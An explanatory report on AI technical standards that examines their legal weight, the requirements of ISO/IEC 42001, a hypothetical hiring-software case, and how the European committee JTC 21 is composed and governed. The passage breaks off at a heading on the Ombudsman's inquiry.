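Courts can also use standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that ran a widely used test would have evidence of diligence, and one that skipped it might have to explain why. But compliance is seldom a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owner responsible even though few tug owners provided radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

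That principle matters for AI because many AI standards are new and lag behind what the best developers can do. Under it, a court might expect a company to take precautions that no standard yet contains.

Standards also have an indirect effect under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Following a harmonised standard may help the maker show that the product met the requirement. Failing to follow a voluntary standard does not by itself trigger the presumption, because the maker may have met the requirement in another way.

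The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments, not companies, to use international standards that are effective and appropriate. If a regulation pursues a recognised aim such as safety and follows an international standard, WTO judges presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The EU once had to change its law on tinned fish because of a voluntary international standard. The law allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines", while the standard let sellers use the name for other species with a suitable qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru, which exported a different species, complained and won in 2002.

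A similar complaint about AI would be harder to win. The EU could answer that ISO/IEC 42001 is an inappropriate basis for its rules because the standard's aims differ from those of Article 17. It is also uncertain how far the agreement, which covers goods, applies to AI supplied as an online service. Nobody can use the agreement to force a private developer to follow a standard.

### How few AI standards carry legal weight

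Only a handful of documents about AI have a clear legal effect through these routes:

| Document | Where | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438 | China | Companies must follow it |
| EN 18286 | European Union | Voluntary, but cited under the AI Act |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Texas | Can support a defence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Colorado's 2024 law | Yardstick and possible defence, as the law was passed |

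National or EU-wide AI rules now rely directly on only the first two standards. Other countries may have more, and some older standards on medical devices or machinery have legal effect for products that contain AI. But several hundred AI standards probably exist, and if the total were 600, two would be only a third of 1%.

The share is small because AI law is new, and it will rise if the Commission cites the other standards it requested. The EU already uses this method widely, with more than 3,600 harmonised standards supporting its laws, according to a Commission proposal published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee. But M/613 covers only ten subjects, so most AI standards would still have no legal force in the EU even if all the requested standards were delivered.

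The claim that developers have to meet standards is therefore true of content labels in China and, to a lesser extent, of quality management in the EU. California comes closest to imposing such a legal duty for the most capable models, by requiring large developers to describe how they use standards they choose themselves.

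## What AI standards require, and how that differs from safety

Most AI standards specify how an organisation should describe, manage or measure an AI system. Few set a safety requirement, a condition the system must meet for its risk to people to count as acceptable. Under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, so a company can conform in full and still sell a system that harms people.

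### Five kinds of content

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, had published 37 documents about AI by mid-2026. Judging by their titles and subjects, they divide roughly like this:

| What the document provides | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, concepts and background | ISO/IEC 22989 (terminology) | 15 |
| Management and life-cycle processes | ISO/IEC 42001 (management systems) | 8 |
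| Risk and impact assessment | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk), 42005 (impact) | 3 |
| Methods for testing, measuring or explaining systems | ISO/IEC 24029 series (robustness), TS 6254 (explainability) | 11 |
| Limits that a system must meet | No clear example | 0 |

Another reader could put several documents in different rows, since the series on data quality alone contains vocabulary, measures and management processes. But no likely re-sorting would put more than one or two documents in the bottom row.

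Other standards need a shared vocabulary, although a vocabulary does not make any system safer by itself. ISO/IEC 42001 lists only one other document, the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, as containing part of its requirements.

The documents on risk and impact are mostly guidance. ISO describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance on managing AI risk, and says any organisation can customise it to its context. ISO/IEC 42005 gives similar guidance on assessing how a system may affect people and society.

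The documents on methods deal more directly with the AI system itself. The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they maintain their performance on new data. Its first part is a technical report that surveys the available methods. The specification TS 6254 covers ways of explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, and TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Two laboratories that use the same method can compare their results, but the method does not specify what result is good enough for a hospital.

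Standards from other bodies are similarly mixed. ITU cites its own Y.3172, which defines data formats and control points for machine learning in 5G networks. It also cites IEEE 7000, which helps engineers identify ethical values and trace them through a design.

### Whether any standard sets a pass mark

Some AI standards contain numerical limits. China's mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438, sets a minimum character size for visible labels, but it does not limit what the AI system may do. GB/T 45654, the Chinese standard on the security of generative AI services, probably comes closer to doing so. It grew out of a technical document that set minimum pass rates for samples of a service's training data and answers, and it appears to keep this approach.

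That kind of pass rate limits how often a service fails, but not how much harm each failure does. One bad answer might be an insult and another dangerous medical advice.

Other standards state conditions without such a number. ETSI's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency, but a level becomes a minimum only when a buyer, a regulator or the developer chooses it.

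Pass marks for safety therefore seem to be rare. In comments to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, respondents asked for AI standards or benchmarks on subjects including acceptable risks and trade-offs. They also asked for standards on the performance of AI models, including their fairness, accuracy and robustness.

### Subjects that lack adequate standards

The environmental scan by ASCET, the American programme on standards for emerging technologies, looked for subjects that standards do not cover. According to ASTM International (2026), the scan combined public standards databases, strategy documents from government and industry, and advice from experts in government, industry and universities.

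ANSI's summary names three main areas where standards are lacking, insufficient or fragmented:

- bias in AI systems
- the origin and history of data
- how people interact with AI systems, interpret their outputs and respond to them

A subject can have a gap in this sense even when documents on it exist. SC 42 has published a report on bias and a specification on treating it, and ISO/IEC 42001 touches on all three subjects. One control in ISO/IEC 42001 has an organisation define a process for recording where its data came from, but the organisation decides what that process involves. A developer could keep a detailed history of every dataset or a single line naming the supplier.

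The gap in standards on human interaction may be the most serious one for safety. Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person who checks the output and can overrule it. If that person trusts the system too much or has only ten seconds for each case, they may approve the output without really checking it. A standard on human interaction could specify how to test whether reviewers catch errors.

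ASCET recommends benchmarks for factuality and trustworthiness, standards-compatible methods of interpreting AI systems, priorities for particular sectors, and more training in risk evaluation. The scan's stated aim is to determine priorities for advancing American leadership in AI, and a consumer group or a hospital regulator might choose different priorities.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs its work on AI. India has adopted the text unchanged, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard is for any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, whatever its size. Its first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The other seven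 contain the main requirements:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the interested parties and the scope of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled records |
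| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving |

Clause 6 contains the core of the approach to risk. In practice an organisation has to take five steps:

1. It sets criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" (6.1.1).
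2. It assesses how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse (6.1.4).
3. It assesses the risks, taking those effects into account, and compares them with its criteria (6.1.2).
4. It chooses measures to deal with the risks and justifies them in a "statement of applicability" (6.1.3).
5. Its designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk (6.1.3).

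A company that takes these steps honestly will probably find problems it would otherwise have missed. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as its own losses. But the company writes the criteria and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the standard sets no limit on how much risk it may accept. Two companies with different criteria could therefore reach opposite decisions about identical systems and both conform to the standard.

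### The 38 controls

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, under nine headings:

| Subject | Controls |
|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 |
| Responsibilities and the reporting of concerns | 2 |
| Resources, such as data, tools and staff | 5 |
| Impact assessment | 4 |
| Life cycle of the AI system | 9 |
| Data | 5 |
| Information for users and others | 4 |
| Responsible use | 3 |
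| Suppliers and customers | 3 |

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, such as a policy, a plan, or the results of an assessment. Two require it to ensure that the system or its data meet stated requirements. Control A.6.2.5 covers the "appropriate requirements" that must be met before deployment, and A.7.4 covers the organisation's requirements for data quality. The organisation writes the data requirements itself, and normally the deployment requirements too.

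An organisation must compare its own measures with the list of controls, but it may leave controls out if it gives a reason, and it may design others. Annex B gives advice on carrying out each control, and an organisation can depart from that advice without explaining why.

Annex B contains the closest thing to a performance target. It suggests that an organisation might choose the F1 score as its measure and then set the value that its system should reach. The F1 score combines two kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1:

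F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

A system with no errors scores 1. The annex advises organisations to consider expert recommendations and existing practice without AI when they choose acceptable values, but it gives no value itself, so a company could set its target at 0.95 or 0.60.

### What a certificate attests

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that an organisation's management system meets the standard. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not the sale of a particular system. It leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Certificates typically last three years, with annual checks.

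The organisation also chooses what the management system covers, which may be only one department or product line. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate's scope includes the product on offer.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Its final draft (ISO, 2025) requires audit teams to know about the relevant kinds of AI, such as image recognition, and the sectors where the client's systems operate. Certifiers may not advise a client on its management system and then certify it. These rules should make audits more competent and impartial, but they still assess the organisation. The draft specifies that the insurance a certifier needs is not product liability cover.

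The general rules for certifiers make the same distinction. According to training material from the accreditation body IAS (2021), a company may not put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

AI products can be certified under ISO/IEC 17065, a separate standard for product certifiers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can serve as part of the evidence, which avoids repeating some checks. But a product certifier also needs requirements for the product itself, which most AI standards lack.

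### Why the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable

The European Commission has given the clearest official account of the gap. It assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. In a reply to questions the European Ombudsman sent in September 2025, it reported that the standard was unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in the overall aim of their management systems.

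ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The effect may be good or bad, and may fall on the organisation or on other people. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a company that sells hiring software, a late launch and an unexpected rise in demand could both count as risks under the standard. Under the Act, the risk is that the software might harm applicants, for instance by discriminating against them.

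The aims differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations. An Article 17 quality system is meant to ensure the provider complies with the Act, whether or not compliance helps the business.

A supporter of the standard could fairly argue that it is flexible enough to serve both aims. A note in clause 6.1.1 lets an organisation use another definition of risk, such as the harm-based one in ISO and IEC's guide for writing safety standards. The AI policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, which would include the AI Act for a company that sells in the EU. A careful company could therefore build a management system that satisfies both the standard and the AI Act.

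But a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity to everyone who follows it, including companies that choose the least demanding reading. The Commission could not safely grant that presumption based on an optional definition. It judged only whether ISO/IEC 42001 was fit for one article of one law, not whether the standard is useful in general.

The standard has since become a European Standard, which may confuse buyers. CEN approved it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026 without changing the text, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. The national bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it by September. The letters "EN" do not mean that the Commission has cited the text, so EN 18286 is the relevant standard for a company that needs a presumption of conformity for its quality management.

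### The Commission's review of the European drafts

In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards that JTC 21 was writing for the AI Act. A dozen officials from several departments and the Commission's research centre took part. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC and plans to use again for its final assessments.

According to the checklist, a standard should:

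- be consistent with EU law, without reinterpreting or unsuitably repeating it
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- contain reproducible tests that can show objectively whether a product meets the law
- set requirements for the product's design and properties, and not for the company's competence or resources

Most AI standards fall far short of these criteria. A clause that lets a developer choose its own measure and target leaves a lot to the developer's discretion. The last criterion is also a poor fit for any management standard, although Article 17 is itself about how a company works. It makes more sense for subjects such as accuracy and robustness, where the law sets requirements for the system.

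The review found three main problems with the draft standards: the level of detail in their technical requirements, how they fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say in its reply whether the drafts had too little or too much detail, but too little is more likely, because it demanded tests and objective criteria.

Standards that are each sound on their own can still leave gaps if they fit together poorly. For example, if the accuracy standard leaves the acceptable error rate to risk management, and the risk management standard refers back to the accuracy standard, neither sets a limit.

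The review covers drafts from early 2025, and JTC 21 has had time to improve them. EN 18286 has since passed the Commission's assessment. But the faults suggest that JTC 21 found it hard to write verifiable requirements, even with a legal instruction to do so.

### A hiring system that meets the standard and still does harm

A hypothetical company sells software that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers this product. The company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which require the software to reach an F1 score of at least 0.80 and reject no more than one in five suitable applicants.

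The company tests the software on 1,000 old applications. Experts had judged 200 of the applicants suitable. The software selects 165 of them for interview and rejects the other 35. It also selects 40 unsuitable applicants. Its score is:

F1 = (2 × 165) ÷ (2 × 165 + 40 + 35) = 330 ÷ 405 = 0.81

The software passes. It rejects 17.5% of suitable applicants, which is also within the company's limit.

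Of the 200 suitable applicants, however, 20 had taken more than a year away from work, mostly to care for a relative. The software rejects 14 of these 20, or 70%, and 21 of the other 180, or about 12%. The company records this difference in the impact assessment. A senior manager accepts it because the overall results meet the targets, and the company tells its customers about the weakness.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company did | What nobody outside the company decided |
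|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | Set its own limits for the F1 score and wrongful rejections | Whether these limits protect applicants |
| 6.1.4, impact assessment | Recorded the higher rejection rate for carers | How large a difference is too large |
| A.6.2.4, testing | Tested the software against its own criteria | Whether an average is the right measure |
| 6.1.3, remaining risk | Had a manager accept it | Whether the people who bear the risk should have to |
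| A.8.2, information for users | Told employers about the weakness | Whether employers should still use the software |

Suppose employers use the software on 100,000 suitable applicants a year and the proportions stay the same. About 10,000 of them will have taken a long break, and the software will reject 7,000 of these. It would reject about 1,200 if it applied the same rejection rate as for other applicants. So about 5,800 people a year will lose a chance of an interview that similar applicants without a break would get.

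An auditor might ask hard questions about the manager's decision. Discrimination law might forbid the result in some countries, and the company's duty to take account of legal requirements would then matter, but the limit would come from the law. Without such a law, the auditor has little basis for refusing a certificate, because the company has assessed the risk, compared it with its criteria and recorded who accepted it.

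Control A.8.3 also requires the company to let people report harmful effects. This helps only if applicants know what happened, and a carer who receives a standard rejection has no way to tell that the career break was the reason.

### Why standards seldom set the limit

One reason is that the science of measuring AI systems is immature. Bisconti and Galisai explain that many systems give different outputs for the same input, so a laboratory that repeats a test may get a different result. Small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Harmful behaviour in generative AI can also depend on a long exchange with a user or on the tools the system can access, which a single score does not capture.

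Rare failures are difficult to measure, even with a stable system. Suppose a standard allowed scanning software to miss at most 2% of tumours. To be 95% confident that the software meets the limit, a laboratory would have to test it on about 150 scans with tumours and find no misses. If the limit were one failure in a million uses, it would need about three million trials without a failure. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble those in actual use.

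ISO and IEC allow only verifiable requirements, so if no reliable test exists for a property, drafters have to leave it out or write requirements for the process around it, such as having a developer keep records of its own tests.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, so better measurement would not settle it. Suppose the hiring company adjusts its software to reject fewer people. The software now selects 185 of the 200 suitable applicants and rejects only 6 of the 20 with a long break, but it also selects 140 unsuitable applicants instead of 40. Its F1 score falls to 0.70, and it fails the company's own test.

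The adjusted software gives interviews to 20 more suitable people and 100 more unsuitable ones. Engineers can measure both effects precisely, but they can't determine by measurement which outcome is better. Employers and applicants could reasonably disagree about that, and a standards committee that chose a limit would be taking a side.

General standards are also written without knowledge of where people will use a system. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable for moderating online content would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis. Risk also depends on the organisation using the system. If software predicts that a machine will fail, the danger depends partly on whether operators believe the warning, which they may not after earlier false alarms.

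Even within medicine, the same software can have very different effects. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, nine in ten of those flagged are ill. In a screening programme where one person in twenty has it, only about one in three of those flagged is ill. A limit that suits the clinic could therefore lead to unnecessary treatment for many healthy people in the screening programme.

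These causes need different remedies. Research can improve the tests, and standards for a single use can account for its context. But someone with the authority must still decide how much harm people should have to accept, because more research cannot settle that question.

### What process and sector standards can add

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would define families of tests, the records developers must keep and the processes they must follow. Sector standards, which they call profiles, would add the limits. A clinical profile, for instance, could set a minimum detection rate for a stated range of patients and require the system's confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups. A rail profile could use some of the same tests with different limits.

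This would solve part of the problem in the hiring example. A recruitment profile could require the software to find a minimum share of suitable applicants in every relevant group, not just on average. The company's software would then fail, however good its records were. Laboratories could reuse the general test methods, so each sector would not have to invent its own.

Bisconti and Galisai also suggest ways to handle imperfect tests. A standard could require the measured properties to stay stable when testers change the conditions in controlled ways, without requiring identical outputs each time. It could also require developers to report the uncertainty in their results. When nobody knows the right limit, a developer could release a system to a few users, with safeguards and close monitoring, before expanding access.

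Process standards are useful because limits work only if someone tests the system, keeps the results and acts on them. They can also help after something has gone wrong. In the hiring example, the impact assessment records that the company knew about the problem and which manager accepted it. A regulator or court with the power to obtain the assessment could use it. Without a management system, the company might never have measured the difference.

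Some of the necessary sector standards may build on existing ones. ITU's list of current kinds of AI standard includes test protocols and evidence thresholds for AI-driven medical software. Medicine also has regulators and established ways of judging clinical evidence. Recruitment has much less to build on, and a committee writing a profile for it would have to choose between competing ideas of fairness.

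So sector standards can deal with the missing context and, as tests improve, with some of the measurement problems. A smaller committee still has to make the value judgement, but the standards make it explicit. They also depend on knowing what a system is for, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test it against a profile for every job its users may give it.

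## Who writes the standards, and with what authority

Deciding how much harm people should accept from AI takes authority as well as knowledge. Critics of the standards system argue that its committees lack that authority, from three premises:

1. AI standards settle questions about fundamental rights, such as how far hiring software may disadvantage one group of applicants.
2. Only accountable bodies that work in the open should settle such questions.
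3. Standards committees are private, work mostly in confidence and lean towards industry.

The argument matters most in the EU, where citation gives a standard legal effect. Most of the evidence concerns JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. Much of it comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and from the Commission's replies to the group.

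### What standards decide about rights

Several duties in the AI Act depend on terms that the Act leaves others to define precisely. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights to be "acceptable". Article 10 deals with bias in data, which Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* counts among the most pressing challenges the Act addresses. A standard that set a maximum level of bias would determine how unequally a system could treat people before its provider lost the presumption of conformity.

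Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observe that the AI Act is the first law to use them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. She wrote in her September 2025 letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

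But many AI standards, such as EN 18286, mostly concern procedures and make few choices of this kind. A provider that follows a standard must still obey discrimination law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act.

When a standard leaves the acceptable level of bias open, the provider chooses it, under even less public control than a standards committee. Critics who want standards to decide less therefore have to say who should decide instead. The European consumer organisation BEUC would have legislators decide. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends a legal ban on using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. This would put these decisions under public control, but Parliament and the member states would have to agree on limits that they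 left out of the AI Act.

### Checking the result instead of the process

The European Commission's main defence is that public institutions control what goes into the process and what comes out. The Commission requests the standards and assesses the finished text, and member states and the European Parliament have the right to object. In February 2026 the Commission also had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied.

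The Commission's own staff assess the AI standards. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but the firm also has people in JTC 21. After Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

These checks can stop a standard that falls short of the law, but the law often permits several answers. Suppose JTC 21 had to decide how far the rejection rates of two groups of applicants may differ, and both 5 and 15 percentage points met the legal requirements. The European Commission says it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets those requirements. If the committee chose 15, its choice would stand, and applicants could not find out the reason for it.

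Negotiators from the Parliament, the member states and the Commission also settle the final text of many EU laws in closed meetings. However, the public knows who those negotiators are, and voters can eventually replace the politicians among them. People outside the standards system have no such way to hold a JTC 21 expert to account.

### What outsiders can see

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part in the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's JTC 21 newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), therefore has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of any draft.

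JTC 21's membership list is also closed to the public. It shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so even Commission officials who can see the list cannot tell from it whether a French expert works for a university or for Microsoft.

The rule on naming other participants is narrower than critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The European Commission quotes a longer passage, in which the ban applies to people who use information from outside the official minutes and does not apply if there is consent. Participants may still read the rule more strictly. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

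JTC 21 has published more about its work than most committees. Its chair released a dashboard of projects in 2024, and the committee has a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can read a draft at the enquiry stage, but by then the experts have usually settled most of its content.

The Internet Engineering Task Force shows that more openness is possible. It publishes its drafts and its working groups' email discussions, and anyone can read its finished standards for free. But unlike many members of CEN and CENELEC, it does not depend on selling standards.

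### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory looked for JTC 21's members mainly by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
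| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, without a breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. The European Commission seemed to agree at first, acknowledging in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) that industry still represented the majority of participants, though the Commission had no official figures.

Two months later, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the definitions.

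The committee probably did not change that much in two months. One possible explanation is how consultants were classified. Even if all 29 "others" in the campaigners' sample count as non-industry, that side has only 65 of the 143 people, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, it would have 72, a majority.

Consultants are hard to classify because they don't have to declare who pays them. A consultant advising a hospital and one advising a software company may both honestly call themselves independent. Sources told the campaigners that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

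Different response rates could have the same effect. Suppose a committee of 200 has 110 experts from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 50 of the first group and 60 of the second answer a questionnaire, the second group makes up 55% of respondents but only 45% of the committee. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The LinkedIn search missed more than a quarter of the registered experts, since the Commission knew of more than 200 at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants can win clients by advertising it, while civil servants usually have less to gain.

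Neither count therefore shows who has the majority. The campaigners' figures also only weakly support the claim that the largest technology companies dominate. Their search found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, which is at least 15 people, or about a tenth of the sample. More than half of the corporate representatives were European. The claim of dominance depends more on who is active and who votes than on these numbers.

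### The national committees behind the vote

Only national bodies can vote on JTC 21's drafts, so the membership of their mirror committees may matter more than that of JTC 21 itself. Few publish lists. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three:

| Mirror committee | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
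| Netherlands (52 members) | 58% | Not given | Fewer groups than Philips has branches on the committee |

The committees' own lists are better evidence than the LinkedIn search. They show that industry has the largest share of members on the committees that form three countries' positions, and two of those countries are among Europe's most influential. The lists do not show how the committees decided on any particular clause, and industry members often disagree with one another. For example, a hospital supplier that buys AI models may want strict rules for the companies that make them.

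Lists also give little information about who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. Those five are more likely to come from companies that can pay staff to spend weeks on a draft.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The heads must present the position their national committee agreed on, so they cannot simply vote as their employer wants. But they can influence that position beforehand, and one expert said the way a delegate abstains can prompt others to object.

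Microsoft also hosted JTC 21's plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. When asked about the Dublin meeting, the European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath. Such sponsorship looks bad, but it is weak evidence that the companies influenced the text of the standards.

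### Barriers to taking part

An expert normally joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee. The fee is small for a multinational, which can also join the national body in every country where it has a branch, whereas a small company or local charity can usually join only one.

To weaken a clause on human oversight, a company with offices in seven countries can send an employee to each country's mirror committee, and those committees may appoint all seven to the same working group. The group works by consensus, so seven experts from seven countries can look like broad agreement. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where this happened: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." A former employee of BEUC described similar cases.

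Participation also takes time. A single standard can take years, and one non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel, though they can also join the committee's meetings online. Over 160 people attended the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, online or in person, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Attending online avoids the fare, but a volunteer still has to set aside four working days.

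Newcomers can struggle even after they join the drafting. It often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can offer its own internal policy as the starting text, while a charity that has never run an AI system has no such document to offer. A standard close to the company's policy will be cheap for the company to follow.

Having to pay for the texts is a smaller barrier. Ten standards at the German price of EN 18286 would cost about €1,500. Since the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, people can ask the Commission for a standard it has cited instead of buying it, but this does not help someone who wants to study a draft or an ISO text that the Commission has not cited.

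### The groups the EU pays to take part

EU law tries to offset these barriers by funding four organisations that represent wider interests. The European Commission gives their average yearly funding for all their work on standards, of which AI is only one part:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
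| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

All four can send experts and comment on drafts, but none can vote. Other organisations also take part, including 5Rights, a children's rights group, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The Commission says civil society has more experts in this work than in the work for any other product safety law.

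Leadership posts matter as well as numbers. SBS, a small-business organisation rather than a technology giant, led the working group behind EN 18286, the only standard yet cited under the AI Act. The group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and it agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, according to ETUC. SBS's leadership is less reassuring for consumers and workers, since small businesses also sell AI systems and may prefer rules that are cheap to follow.

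ANEC has also developed a checklist for judging whether an AI standard adequately protects consumers and human rights. Lawyers and consumer groups who cannot write test methods could use such a checklist to contribute to standards.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that large companies do not always win. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it did not match the Act, and the argument took up more than a year. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

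In that dispute, the law probably mattered more than the number of civil society experts. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the international definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it under EU law. Once a standard had to fit the AI Act, the objectors could appeal to the Act's wording and to the Commission. They would have had no such support in a committee writing a purely voluntary standard.

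Changes in procedure can also bring back unequal influence. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by having small groups of already active experts finish six late drafts, which worried some members of JTC 21.

### The international level and poorer countries

The four funded organisations have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees, where many European standards originate. In 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones, according to CEN-CENELEC figures cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, more than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

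Industry's position appears stronger at that level, though the evidence is poor. A 2004 study found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants in ISO's work and non-governmental organisations 3%. No newer figures seem to be public. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend in person.

Poorer countries face the same barriers on a larger scale. Developing countries have more than four-fifths of the world's population but made up only about a third of SC 42's 75 member countries in September 2025. Only two of the 15 convenors came from countries usually classed as developing, China and South Africa, and China has far more money and expertise for this work than most other developing countries.

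The workload alone may keep a small national body from participating. SC 42 had 48 documents in progress in July 2026. If all of them came to a vote within three years, a participating member would have to vote on more than one a month. To vote well, it would need experts on subjects from data quality to the safety of machinery.

These countries may have to accept the resulting international standards anyway because of WTO rules. If no one on a committee writing a speech recognition test speaks a language with little recorded speech, the test may ignore such languages. A country where millions of people speak one could then import software that passes the test but works poorly for them.

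Equal voting gives some protection, but a vote at the end cannot easily add a problem that nobody raised during drafting.

### Why industry experts are there

Companies build the systems and know which tests are practical and how models fail. They are also the standards' main users, and a standard they cannot apply will protect nobody. The European Commission makes both points and considers a central role for industry reasonable.

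This is a strong argument for including industry in writing the standards, but a weaker one for letting industry decide how much risk other people should bear, because that is a value judgement.

The people who use a standard are also often different from the people it affects. A company can choose whether to follow EN 18286, although the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes the incentives to do so as impractical for most firms to ignore. A job applicant has no say in this and may never learn which standard the employer's software met.

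One solution would be for industry experts to develop the tests and for a public authority to decide what results are acceptable, after hearing from the people affected. The authority would still need staff who understood the tests well enough to notice when a company called an achievable result impossible.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

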